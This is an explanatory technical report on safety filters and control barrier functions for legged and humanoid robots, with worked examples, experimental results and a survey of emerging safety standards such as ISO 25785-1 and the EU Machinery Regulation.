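Suppose the robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second, so that $h = 0.44$, and the policy commands an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared. With $\alpha = 2$, the filter replaces this with a deceleration of 0.83 metres per second squared, while with $\alpha = 5$ it only reduces the acceleration to 0.92. A small $\alpha$ makes the robot brake early and gently, while a large one lets it get close and then brakes hard. With either value, the filter applies full braking when $h$ is zero.

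If the robot takes 0.1 seconds to begin braking, it covers another $0.1v$ metres first. The speed limit then solves

$$0.1v + \frac{v^2}{4} = 1$$

which gives about 1.81 metres per second.

### Computing the safe set by reachability

An engineer can guess the right barrier for a braking robot, but not for a robot that might have to swing a leg or twist its body to avoid a collision. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis calculates the safe set instead. Let $m(x)$ be the current margin of safety, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The analysis looks for a value $V$ that satisfies

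$$V(x) = \min\left(m(x),\ \max_u V(x')\right)$$

where $x'$ is the state that follows when the robot carries out command $u$. The value is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it always chooses the best command. If it is negative, no command can prevent a failure. The Hamilton-Jacobi equation is the continuous-time version of this rule.

A computer can solve it by working backward from the failures. Imagine a robot that moves in whole squares toward a wall and can lower its speed by one square per step before it moves:

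1. The computer marks every state in which the robot has hit the wall.
2. A robot one square away at speed 2 can slow to speed 1 at best, which takes it into the wall. The computer marks that state too.
3. A robot three squares away at speed 3 can slow to speed 2, which puts it one square away at speed 2. That state already has a mark, so this one gets one as well.
4. The computer repeats this until it finds nothing new to mark. The unmarked states are the largest possible safe set.

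For the braking robot, this procedure would recover $d \ge v^2/2a$ without anyone supplying the formula. But it needs a table with an entry for every state, so, like verification, it becomes impractical as the number of dimensions grows. With 100 values per dimension, the table for a quadruped would have $10^{72}$ entries. Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate $V$ from simulated runs. A network needs far less memory, but there is no longer a proof because nobody has checked the rule at every state.

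### Agile But Safe

He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Agile But Safe*, used a learned value of this kind on a Unitree Go1, a quadruped of about 12 kilograms. The robot ran among obstacles at up to 3.1 metres per second, whereas earlier quadrupeds that avoided collisions had mostly stayed below 1. The system has four neural networks, which the team trained in simulation:

- A vision network converts depth images into the distances to obstacles along 11 rays, spread over 90 degrees in front of the robot.
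- An agile policy runs to a goal as fast as it can. Its reward drops by 100 for a collision, so it already avoids many obstacles.
- A reach-avoid network predicts whether the agile policy will get to the goal without a collision.
- A recovery policy follows velocity commands as quickly as possible and may drop onto its knees to brake harder.

The reach-avoid value follows the rule

$$V(s) = \max\left\{\zeta(s),\ \min\{l(s),\ V(s')\}\right\}$$

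where $\zeta$ is 1 in a collision and $-1$ otherwise, and $l$ is negative at the goal and positive elsewhere. (The signs are the reverse of those for $h$, so a negative value is good.) Suppose the robot is one step from the goal, with $l = 0.6$, and the next state is at the goal with a value of $-0.2$. The current value is then $\max\{-1, \min\{0.6, -0.2\}\} = -0.2$, which is safe. If the next state is a collision with a value of 1, the current value is 0.6, and the warning passes back to earlier states in the same way. Running out of time also counts as a failure.

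Full reachability analysis determines whether any sequence of commands could save the robot. This network only predicts what the agile policy will do, so the team could train it on 200,000 recorded runs without searching over commands. When the network predicts a failure, a different policy may still prevent it.

While the predicted value is below $-0.05$, the agile policy stays in control. Otherwise, the system searches for the velocity that brings the robot closest to its goal while keeping the predicted value below $-0.05$. The recovery policy then follows that velocity until the agile policy is safe again. This assumes that the recovery policy can reach the chosen velocity almost at once.

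The team tested the system in 10,000 simulated runs for each of three trained versions, with eight obstacles in an area of 5.5 by 4 metres. They compared it with a policy from constrained training by the Lagrangian method, and also added the filter to that policy:

| System | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Average speed when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agile policy alone | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
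| Agile policy with filter | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |
| Constrained policy alone | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 m/s |
| Constrained policy with filter | 70.5% | 2.8% | 26.7% | 1.22 m/s |

The filter cut collisions by about 70% for both policies. It hardly changed how often the agile policy reached the goal, because in most of the runs that would have ended in a collision, the robot instead got stuck or moved too slowly to reach it. These failures are much safer for people nearby than collisions.

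The training labels also mattered a lot. The team made the labels rise gradually from $-0.8$ to 1 over the last ten steps before each collision. Without this gradual rise, the network often missed the danger at the sides of obstacles, and the robot collided in 14.7% of runs.

On the real Go1, the system succeeded in at least nine of ten runs at each of three sites. In a dim corridor, it collided once because the vision network had missed an object. Even 30 runs with no collisions would be compatible with a collision rate of 10%. He and colleagues trained the value network only on stationary obstacles, and they warn that the robot may hit something that moves faster than its recovery policy can. In training, that policy followed commands of up to 1.5 metres per second, and a running child is faster than that. The camera would also miss a child coming from behind.

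### SHIELD: a filter above the walking policy

*SHIELD* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) filters the velocity command sent to a humanoid's walking policy, because filtering its joint commands would require an accurate model of the whole body. The barrier treats a Unitree G1 as a point that moves at the commanded velocity. The filter therefore needs no access to the policy's weights, and it worked with both Unitree's own controller and one the team had trained.

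A real G1 doesn't follow velocity commands exactly. The team recorded about six minutes of walking with each controller and trained a network to predict the errors and how much they vary. The filter corrects the command for the average error, then requires

$$\mathbb{E}[h_{k+1}] \ge \rho\, h_k$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value and $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. A value of $\rho$ near 1 makes the robot more cautious. The team chooses an acceptable risk of leaving the safe set within $K$ steps, and the software computes $\rho$ from that risk and the size of the errors.

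In tests with fixed obstacles, the G1 hit an obstacle when it simply followed a planned path. With a standard barrier filter, it either hit the obstacle or took almost twice as long to reach the goal. With SHIELD, it passed the obstacles without contact and also avoided pedestrians outdoors, even when an operator steered it straight at them. The team doesn't report how many trials it ran or how many failed.

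The probabilistic guarantee weakens quickly over time because it adds up the risks of successive periods. In the team's simulation, each period of ten steps lasted 0.1 seconds, so a minute contains 600 periods. If each period may carry a risk of up to 1%, the bound for a minute is 600%, which guarantees nothing. A bound of 1% per minute would require a risk of no more than 1 in 60,000 per period. The simulated robot did much better than its bound, but that is evidence from testing, like the hours of Spot's test fleet.

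The guarantee also covers the robot walking into people but not falling on them. The software models an obstacle as a cylinder with a radius of 0.3 metres and keeps a margin of 0.38 metres around the robot's centre of mass. A toppling G1 could hit someone well outside that margin. The proof covers only one obstacle at a time, though the filter also worked with several.

### Training with the filter, then removing it

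Later that year, the same group moved the filter into training. In *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025), the policy proposes a velocity, a barrier function corrects it if necessary, and the simulated robot carries out the corrected version. Each correction reduces the reward. If the policy approaches the pillar at 1 metre per second where the limit is 0.6, the penalty before weighting is 0.4 for the violation plus 0.47 for the size of the correction. The finished policy is meant to stay safe without a filter on the robot.

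To find out which parts of the method matter, the team trained a simulated point robot to reach a goal among obstacles. These are its success rates in 1,000 random layouts:

| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward penalty only | No figure | 91.9% |
| Neither | No figure | 51.4% |

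With the filter turned off, a policy trained with only the filter did worse than a policy trained without one. It had presumably learned to rely on the corrections, as ToddlerBot came to rely on its ropes. The reward penalty prevents this, and in this test it accounts for almost all of the benefit that remains once the filter is off. The filter's contribution was clearer when the team added random disturbances to the motion in training. The policy trained with both the filter and the penalty reached 91.7%, compared with 87.6% for the one trained with only the penalty.

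The finished policy steered a real G1 around obstacles even when the operator directed it toward them. The robot also climbed stairs 30 centimetres high, where it caught its feet and stumbled under an otherwise similar policy. For the stairs, $h$ was the distance between the swinging foot and the next riser. Again, the team does not report how many trials it ran.

Yang and colleagues argue that noisy position estimates and limited computing power make a filter hard to run on a humanoid. That is a real problem, but removing the filter raised the failure rate in their own test from 1% to 7.3%. Removing it also eliminates the safety guarantee, leaving a trained network whose behavior outside its training conditions is as uncertain as that of any other.

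### Ranked limits on a hexapod

The six-legged robot of Wang and colleagues has its filter at the level of the joints. Its policy sets targets for 18 joints, and an optimizer that runs 500 times a second works out the joint accelerations, ground forces and torques together. It deals with the requirements in order, and a lower one can use only the freedom that the higher ones leave:

1. The solution must obey the equations of motion and keep joint angles and torques within their limits.
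2. The joints should follow the policy's targets.
3. Feet on the ground should not slip, and their forces should stay within what the ground can support.
4. The body should not rock or bounce.

Preventing slips ranks below following the policy, so the optimizer will let a foot slip if the policy's targets require it. The solution can miss even the top-level requirements, which are called "hard constraints". Each requirement has a slack variable that measures how far the solution misses it, and the optimizer minimizes this variable but can't always make it zero.

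In simulation, the team counted slips of more than 4 centimetres, joint collisions and torques above 20 newton-metres in 20 runs on a slope and stairs. Their system had three such events, while two learned policies without constraints had 14 each. A conventional controller with the same limits had two, but it could not climb the stairs and its top speed was 1.8 metres per second, against 2.3.

For a hardware test, the team covered foam padding with oiled plastic film, wrapped the robot's feet in plastic and commanded a speed of 1 metre per second. With the optimizer, the robot reached that speed in 0.3 seconds and broke none of the limits. With the same policy and an ordinary PD controller, it took 1 second, later slipped badly, and exceeded its torque limit as its joints collided.

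The engineers could also change the limits without retraining. When they lowered the friction value used by the optimizer, the feet slipped less and each stride carried the robot farther. In normal use, a neural network estimates the friction, so the ground-force limit is only as accurate as that estimate, even though it is a mathematical constraint.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof for a barrier function relies on a model of the robot. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that if the model is slightly wrong, the robot stays in an enlarged version of the safe set. For example, if the robot drifts toward the pillar up to 0.1 metres per second faster than commanded and $\alpha = 2$, $h$ can fall to $-0.1/2$, or 5 centimetres past the limit. The engineer can add 5 centimetres to the margin to compensate, but only if they know the size of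 the error in advance.

The braking example shows what happens when larger assumptions fail. The filter allows 2 metres per second at a distance of 1 metre. The last column gives the speed at which the robot hits the obstacle if it brakes as hard as it can from there:

| What is actually true | Safe speed at 1 m | Impact speed from 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Every assumption holds | 2.00 m/s | No impact |
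| Slippery floor, deceleration of only 1 m/s² | 1.41 m/s | 1.41 m/s |
| Obstacle 0.2 m closer than measured | 1.79 m/s | 0.89 m/s |
| Brakes respond 0.1 s late | 1.81 m/s | 0.89 m/s |
| Heavy load, motors manage only 1.33 m/s² | 1.63 m/s | 1.15 m/s |
| Person walks toward the robot at 0.5 m/s | 1.56 m/s | 1.50 m/s, relative |

An error of 20 centimetres can cause an impact at 0.89 metres per second, close to the limit of 0.93 calculated earlier for a 4-kilogram arm hitting a person's chest. A whole robot has much more mass than that arm. The values can also change with the wear and sensor drift that Nguyen and colleagues describe, so a deceleration measured on new rubber feet may be too high an estimate a year later.

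Motor limits need particular care. In their first simulation of a car's cruise control, Ames and colleagues put no limit on the wheel force, and the filter kept a safe distance by exceeding the usual comfort limits on acceleration and braking. They then designed a new barrier that accounted for the available braking force. They described how to handle limited commands as an open question for barriers that need more than one derivative.

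There must also be a command that satisfies every limit at once. If one rule requires the robot to slow down at 2 metres per second squared or more and another allows at most 1.5, the optimization has no solution. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to check in advance that safety and motor limits are compatible. The method applies to linear systems, such as a mass that speeds up and slows down along a line, but a walking robot, with its feet landing and lifting off, is not linear.

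### When staying upright conflicts with avoiding a person

A humanoid that wants to stop has to put a foot far enough in front of its body. In a simple pendulum model of walking, the front of the foot must land at least

$$s = v\sqrt{\frac{z}{g}}$$

ahead of the centre of mass, where $z$ is the height of the centre of mass and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. With $z = 0.8$ metres and a speed of 1.5 metres per second, $s$ is 0.43 metres. Now suppose a child runs in front of the robot, leaving only 0.3 metres of clear floor. The balance rule requires a step of at least 0.43 metres and the collision rule allows at most 0.3. A sideways step doesn't help much, because it doesn't stop the robot's forward motion.

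If both rules are hard constraints, the optimizer returns no solution, but the motors still need a command. The engineer has to choose the fallback in advance, because repeating the last command, sending the policy's original command and cutting the power would have very different results.

Ranking the rules resolves the conflict, but not always well. If avoiding contact comes first, the robot doesn't step on the child's foot but may fall on the child with its whole weight. Here, balance should probably come first. But if the child were beside the robot and the floor ahead were empty, falling forward could be safer than taking a recovery step to the side. Slack variables let the optimizer break both rules a little, but the engineer then has to decide how many centimetres of lost balance are worth one centimetre of contact, which is the same problem as choosing penalty weights.

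Slowing down earlier is better because it prevents the conflict. A filter using $h = c - v\sqrt{z/g}$, where $c$ is the length of clear floor ahead, would limit the robot to 1.05 metres per second when only 0.3 metres are free, so the robot could still stop without touching the child. This works if the child approaches gradually, but a child who darts out from behind a pillar, or a shove to the robot's back, can make $h$ negative before the filter has time to act.

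### Proved filters and learned filters

A proof for the braking barrier covers every combination of distance and speed, and an inspector could check it in a few minutes. But the proof treats the robot as a point that slows down at a known rate, so it can't establish whether braking at 2 metres per second squared would tip the robot over. A learned filter can account for such effects if they occur in its training runs, but its mistakes are hard to predict. The 5.7% collision rate of *Agile But Safe* was measured with one arrangement of obstacles and is not a guaranteed upper limit.

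A filter can be called a "barrier" without anyone having proved it safe. The neural control barrier function that Cheng and colleagues tested kept their robot upright less often than CMP, their own command filter. They attribute this to the complicated motion of legged robots, which often violates the barrier condition. The neural barrier was also slower, taking 5.4 milliseconds per decision compared with CMP's 3.0. The verification tools discussed in the section on ANYmal could in principle prove a neural barrier correct, but only for much simpler machines.

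An engineer can use both kinds of filter. A learned filter could handle balance and crowded spaces, while a proved speed limit, placed after it, overrides any command that is too fast for the distance ahead. If each missed one dangerous approach in ten, together they would miss one in a hundred, provided their mistakes were independent. They won't be independent if both filters use the same camera, because both will miss any object the camera misses, like the one in the dim corridor. Giving the speed limit a separate sensor, such as a laser scanner, might therefore prevent more collisions than a better proof would.

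## ISO 25785-1: a safety standard for robots that fall when switched off

A safety filter only helps while the motors can carry out its commands. For most machines, cutting the power is a simpler fallback. A saw stops turning, and brakes hold a fixed robot arm in place. But a dynamically stable robot, which needs active control to stay upright, falls over without power. A working group of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has been writing a safety standard for these robots, ISO 25785-1, since 2025.

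Digit 5, a humanoid that the American company Agility Robotics unveiled in September 2026, illustrates the hazard. *Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026) gives its weight as 284 pounds (129 kilograms) and its height as nearly six feet (about 1.8 metres). If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, a fall releases about 1,100 joules, compared with the 1.6 joules that the chest absorbed in the earlier contact example. If the joints lock while the robot is leaning 6 degrees, it will have tipped almost 60 degrees about a second later.

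### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, the standard for electrical equipment on machines, defines three stop categories:

| Category | Power to the motors | Effect on a walking humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off immediately | It collapses or topples in mid-stride |
| 1 | On until the machine has stopped, then off | It can finish its step and sit down before the power goes off |
| 2 | Stays on after the machine has stopped | It stands still and keeps balancing |

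A category 2 stop suits a robot that pauses to let someone by. But ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows only categories 0 and 1, because a category 2 stop leaves the power on and the machine can start moving again.

Category 0 works even if the software has failed, but the robot falls every time someone presses the button. Category 1 avoids the fall only if the sensors, controller and battery keep working for the few seconds the robot needs to sit down, and one of them may have caused the emergency. Category 1 is usually better for a robot walking on its own, but category 0 would have been better for the H1 on its crane, which would have kept thrashing for those seconds.

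Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes a safety measure that created a new hazard. An earlier version of the Digit robot fell if it had trouble communicating with its external safety controller. The company later put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, so that Digit could stop in a controlled way if it lost communication.

### The gap between three standards

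Companies already use balancing robots in factories and warehouses. BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, the British standards body's notice of the proposal, explains why the existing ISO standards don't cover them:

- ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes robots with actively controlled stability.
- ISO 10218, for industrial robots, does not address the risks of a robot that moves around.
- ISO 13482, for personal care robots, does not apply in industrial environments.

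Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* credits Agility with proposing the new standard, which the company is also helping to write. Manufacturers know best how their robots fail, but they have an interest in requirements their own designs can meet.

According to ISO, the standard will cover legged, wheeled and other robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls, as well as hazards specific to underground, nuclear and explosive environments. ANYmal's missions in tunnels would therefore fall partly outside it. A planned second part will cover installing the robots for particular jobs.

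*ISO/WD 25785-1*, a page from the Serbian standards institute (ISS), lists 21 June 2025 as the end of the comment period for a working draft. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by working group member Novanta, dates the start of development to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which would mean publication around mid-2028. A parallel European project began on 9 January 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*.

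By June 2026 the text had become a committee draft, the latest stage recorded for it. The technical committee studies the draft at this stage (ISO, 2026). At least 75% of the national bodies that vote must then approve a draft standard and, after that, a final draft.

Novanta writes that the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. This approach makes sense while control methods are changing quickly, but an outcome such as "the robot must not fall on anyone" needs an agreed test.

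### What the IEEE study group recommended

*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) presents the findings of a group convened by the engineers' association IEEE. The group found no published standard test for a humanoid's stability, so each manufacturer must prove on its own that its robot is safe enough.

It recommends that the standards bodies ASTM and IEEE first develop measurements and tests, and that ISO and its electrical counterpart, IEC, then turn them into minimum safety requirements. The proposed tests include pushing a standing robot, walking it over uneven ground, loading it with different weights, and making it fall to measure the impact. One candidate measurement is the capture point, the place where a robot must step to come to rest, which the last section used to find the minimum stopping step.

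The group acknowledges that there are too many combinations of task, floor and disturbance to test them all, and that nobody has shown a robot that passes the tests will also perform well at work. It therefore also wants a guarantee that the robot will behave safely in service, for example through stability constraints in its controller. As the work on ANYmal showed, nobody can yet prove such a guarantee for a full walking robot.

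On classification, the group advises against defining "humanoid" at all. It would sort all robots by what they can do, how they behave and where they work. One of its example scales rates the response to an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power:

| Level | Response |
|---|---|
| 0 | Cut power to everything at once |
| 1 | Use brakes to absorb the robot's energy |
| 2 | Curl up, regardless of the surroundings |
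| 3 | Look at the surroundings and move to a safe state |
| 4 | Always move in such a way that a sudden collapse would not endanger anyone |

Curling up needs power, so a robot rated at level 2 may still drop like one at level 0 if its battery fails. The group adds a sublevel to level 3 for robots with enough reserve power to finish the movement. Level 4 doesn't require any part of the robot to work after the fault, but it is the hardest to achieve. For example, a robot in a narrow aisle with a person on each side has no safe direction to fall.

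To study how people interact with robots, the group used fifty survey responses and twelve interviews. Respondents commonly said that people overestimate what a humanlike robot can sense and do, so they may not keep a safe distance. The group recommends that robots signal their next movement and that designers account for where a robot might fall.

### Why a safety function needs a failure rate

A safety function detects a hazard and responds to it, for example by stopping a robot when someone opens a gate. If it fails unnoticed, the next person through the gate has no protection. Where people come through many times a day, an unnoticed failure can soon lead to an accident, so engineers need to know how often such failures happen. ISO 13849 sorts safety functions into five performance levels:

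| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 100,000 to 330,000 hours |
| c | $10^{-6}$ to $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 1 to 10 million hours |
| e | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 10 to 100 million hours |

Prather and Keller note that ISO 10218 typically requires level d for an industrial robot's most critical safety functions. A fleet of 150 robots, each working 20 hours a day, runs for 3,000 hours daily. At the worst end of level a, one of the fleet's safety functions would fail about every three days, compared with about every 11 months at the worst end of level d.

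Engineers can establish these rates without waiting millions of hours, because they know roughly how often relays, chips and sensors fail. They also use two channels that check each other. Suppose each channel fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and 2% of those failures affect both channels at once, for example through overheating (illustrative figures). If the cross-checks catch nearly all the others, the function fails at a rate of

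$$0.02 \times 10^{-5} = 2 \times 10^{-7} \text{ per hour}$$

or once in 5 million hours, which is level d.

This calculation doesn't work for a neural network policy. The computer that runs it can fail at random, but the network itself doesn't wear out. It fails in situations it can't handle, and a second copy with the same inputs would make the same mistake at the same moment.

The failure rate also depends on the surroundings. Suppose a policy recovers from 999 of every 1,000 shoves. In a crowded warehouse with one shove an hour, the robot falls once in 1,000 hours, which is too often even for level a. In a quiet warehouse with one shove a year, it falls once in 8.8 million hours, which would be level d.

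Prather and Keller similarly argue that failures per hour are a poor measure of instability, because a robot can fall without any component malfunctioning. Self-driving cars have the same problem, and the car industry uses a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise when everything works as designed. Prather and Keller recommend a comparable analysis for humanoids.

### How Digit separates safety from walking

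Manufacturers avoid certifying the learned policy by giving the robot a second, much simpler controller. NVIDIA, whose simulation software Agility uses, says that the whole-body control of Agility's robot Digit is trained in simulation before deployment. Digit also has a safety PLC, a small industrial computer that intervenes if the main control system has a bug or issues a bad command. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that the robot's safety functions meet Performance Level d.

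A controller like this can run a short, fixed program that engineers can check completely. For a category 1 stop, it might request the stop, wait three seconds and then cut the power, regardless of what the learned controller has done. Engineers can certify that sequence to level d, but the certificate would not cover whether the robot has sat down by the time the power goes off.

Suppose each of 150 robots sits down 30 times a day because someone is nearby, and one attempt in 1,000 ends in a fall. There would then be four or five falls a day, each near a person. Earlier Digits could be less reliable because they worked behind barriers. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, told Bloomberg that a warehouse can't put plexiglass walls around each of 150 robots, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026).

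Digit 5 is meant to work without barriers. When it detects someone nearby, it can move out of the way, stop or sit down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes around a corner. Agility calls this cooperative safety, where people and robots share a space but keep a safe distance. The contact force limits discussed earlier would therefore matter mainly when something has gone wrong.

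How far away the robot has to notice someone depends on how fast it can sit. If a person approaches at speed $K$, the robot takes $t_1$ to detect them and $t_2$ to sit down, and it could topple over a distance $L$, then it needs

$$S = K(t_1 + t_2) + L$$

If a person walks briskly at 1.6 metres per second, and a 1.8-metre-tall robot takes 0.3 seconds to detect them and 2 seconds to sit (both times are illustrative), the distance is about 5.5 metres. A person who comes around a corner 2 metres away would reach the robot in 1.25 seconds, while it was still sitting down. A warehouse might therefore need mirrors, sensors at corners or a slower walking speed there.

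Sitting down also helps only if the robot detects the person, and Digit 5 does this with AI running on an NVIDIA computer. The detector therefore raises the same problem of certifying a neural network. If people approach a robot ten times an hour, a detector at level d may miss at most one approach in 10 million. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take 30 million approaches without a miss, by the rule used for Spot's test fleet. A separate sensor, like the one suggested for safety filters, would reduce the testing needed.

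Agility Robotics says it wants to measure how often its AI models fail, detect failures as they happen, and monitor robots in service. It has not published a failure rate for the detector. Its robots have logged more than 65,000 hours. Even if none of those hours included a dangerous failure, they would only support a claim of at most one dangerous failure per 22,000 hours, which is level a. The hours also came from earlier models behind barriers, so they are weak evidence of how safely the robots would share a floor with people.

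Koetsier reports that early access to Digit 5 will begin in mid-2027, about a year before ISO 25785-1 is due. The first customers will have to rely on Agility's own risk assessment and on standards written for other machines.

### The EU's rules for learned safety functions

Standards are usually voluntary, but the EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, is law. It replaces the older Machinery Directive and applies from 20 January 2027, a date corrected from 14 January in the original text. Agility plans to expand in Europe in early 2027 and was still preparing to do so shortly before it unveiled Digit 5.

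The regulation has special rules for systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. Manufacturers can certify many other machines themselves, but an independent body has to assess these systems. For control systems with self-evolving behaviour that can operate with some autonomy, the regulation also sets these requirements:

- The system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
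- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year.

The regulation's definitions don't include "self-evolving", so it's unclear whether the term covers a network that stays fixed after training. A narrow reading would exempt most of the policies in the earlier sections. A broad reading would probably cover Digit's detector, because the detector triggers a protective action. It might also cover a walking policy, if keeping the robot upright counts as a safety function. Prather and Keller treat balance as part of the safety system, which would favour the broad reading.

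The data requirement could help investigators find out why a robot hit someone. However, it is meant to let authorities check that the machine complies, so it wouldn't give an injured child's family a right to the logs.

### China's first humanoid standards

China has published six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) describes five sets of technical requirements and one standard for a simulated test platform. The standards mostly set minimum performance levels. A humanoid must be able to walk at 1 metre per second on flat ground without a load, and pick up rigid objects with one arm in at least 90% of attempts. It must also update its whole-body movements at least every 20 milliseconds, or 50 times a second, which is how often a typical learned policy makes decisions.

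The main safety figure is a speed of 0.5 metres per second near people. The newspaper calls it a "red line" but also a recommended maximum, so it may not be a firm limit. Moving this slowly would shorten the robot's stopping distance and give people more time to move away. But the figure limits only walking speed, and a robot standing still can kick much faster than that.

China also led the work on a standard published around 1 September 2026, which the Chinese news site 中国网 (2026) calls the world's first international standard for legged robots. The Russian technology site iXBT (2026) says it includes tests on stairs, slopes and obstacles. The standard is probably ISO 18646-5, a set of performance tests for legged locomotion that was almost finished when the IEEE group reported. If so, it covers how to measure how well a robot walks but doesn't set safety requirements.

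### Which rules would reach a public show

At least six of the seven injuries in China described earlier happened in places such as malls, a museum and an amusement park. The rules would apply to such places roughly as follows:

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Effect on a public performance |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft | None, because it covers only workplaces that restrict public access |
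| ISO 13482, new edition | Final draft | Probably covers the robot as a commercial service robot |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from January 2027 | Covers most robots sold in the EU, but does not tell a venue where to put barriers |
| China's six standards | In force from April 2027 | May limit walking speed near the audience |
| Beijing's pilot scheme | Running in one development zone | Directly covers safety officers and electronic fences at shows |

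ISO 25785-1 would not apply to a robot in a shopping mall even if the same model also worked in a factory. A robot that an operator steers entirely by remote control would be outside its scope in either place.

The new edition of ISO 13482 seems the most relevant of the international standards. ISO says it covers service robots in personal and commercial use, including the conditions for physical contact with people. According to Prather and Keller, the current edition calls for designers to minimize instability and refers to stability tests for wheelchairs. Those tests don't cover a robot that balances by taking steps or performs a spinning kick.
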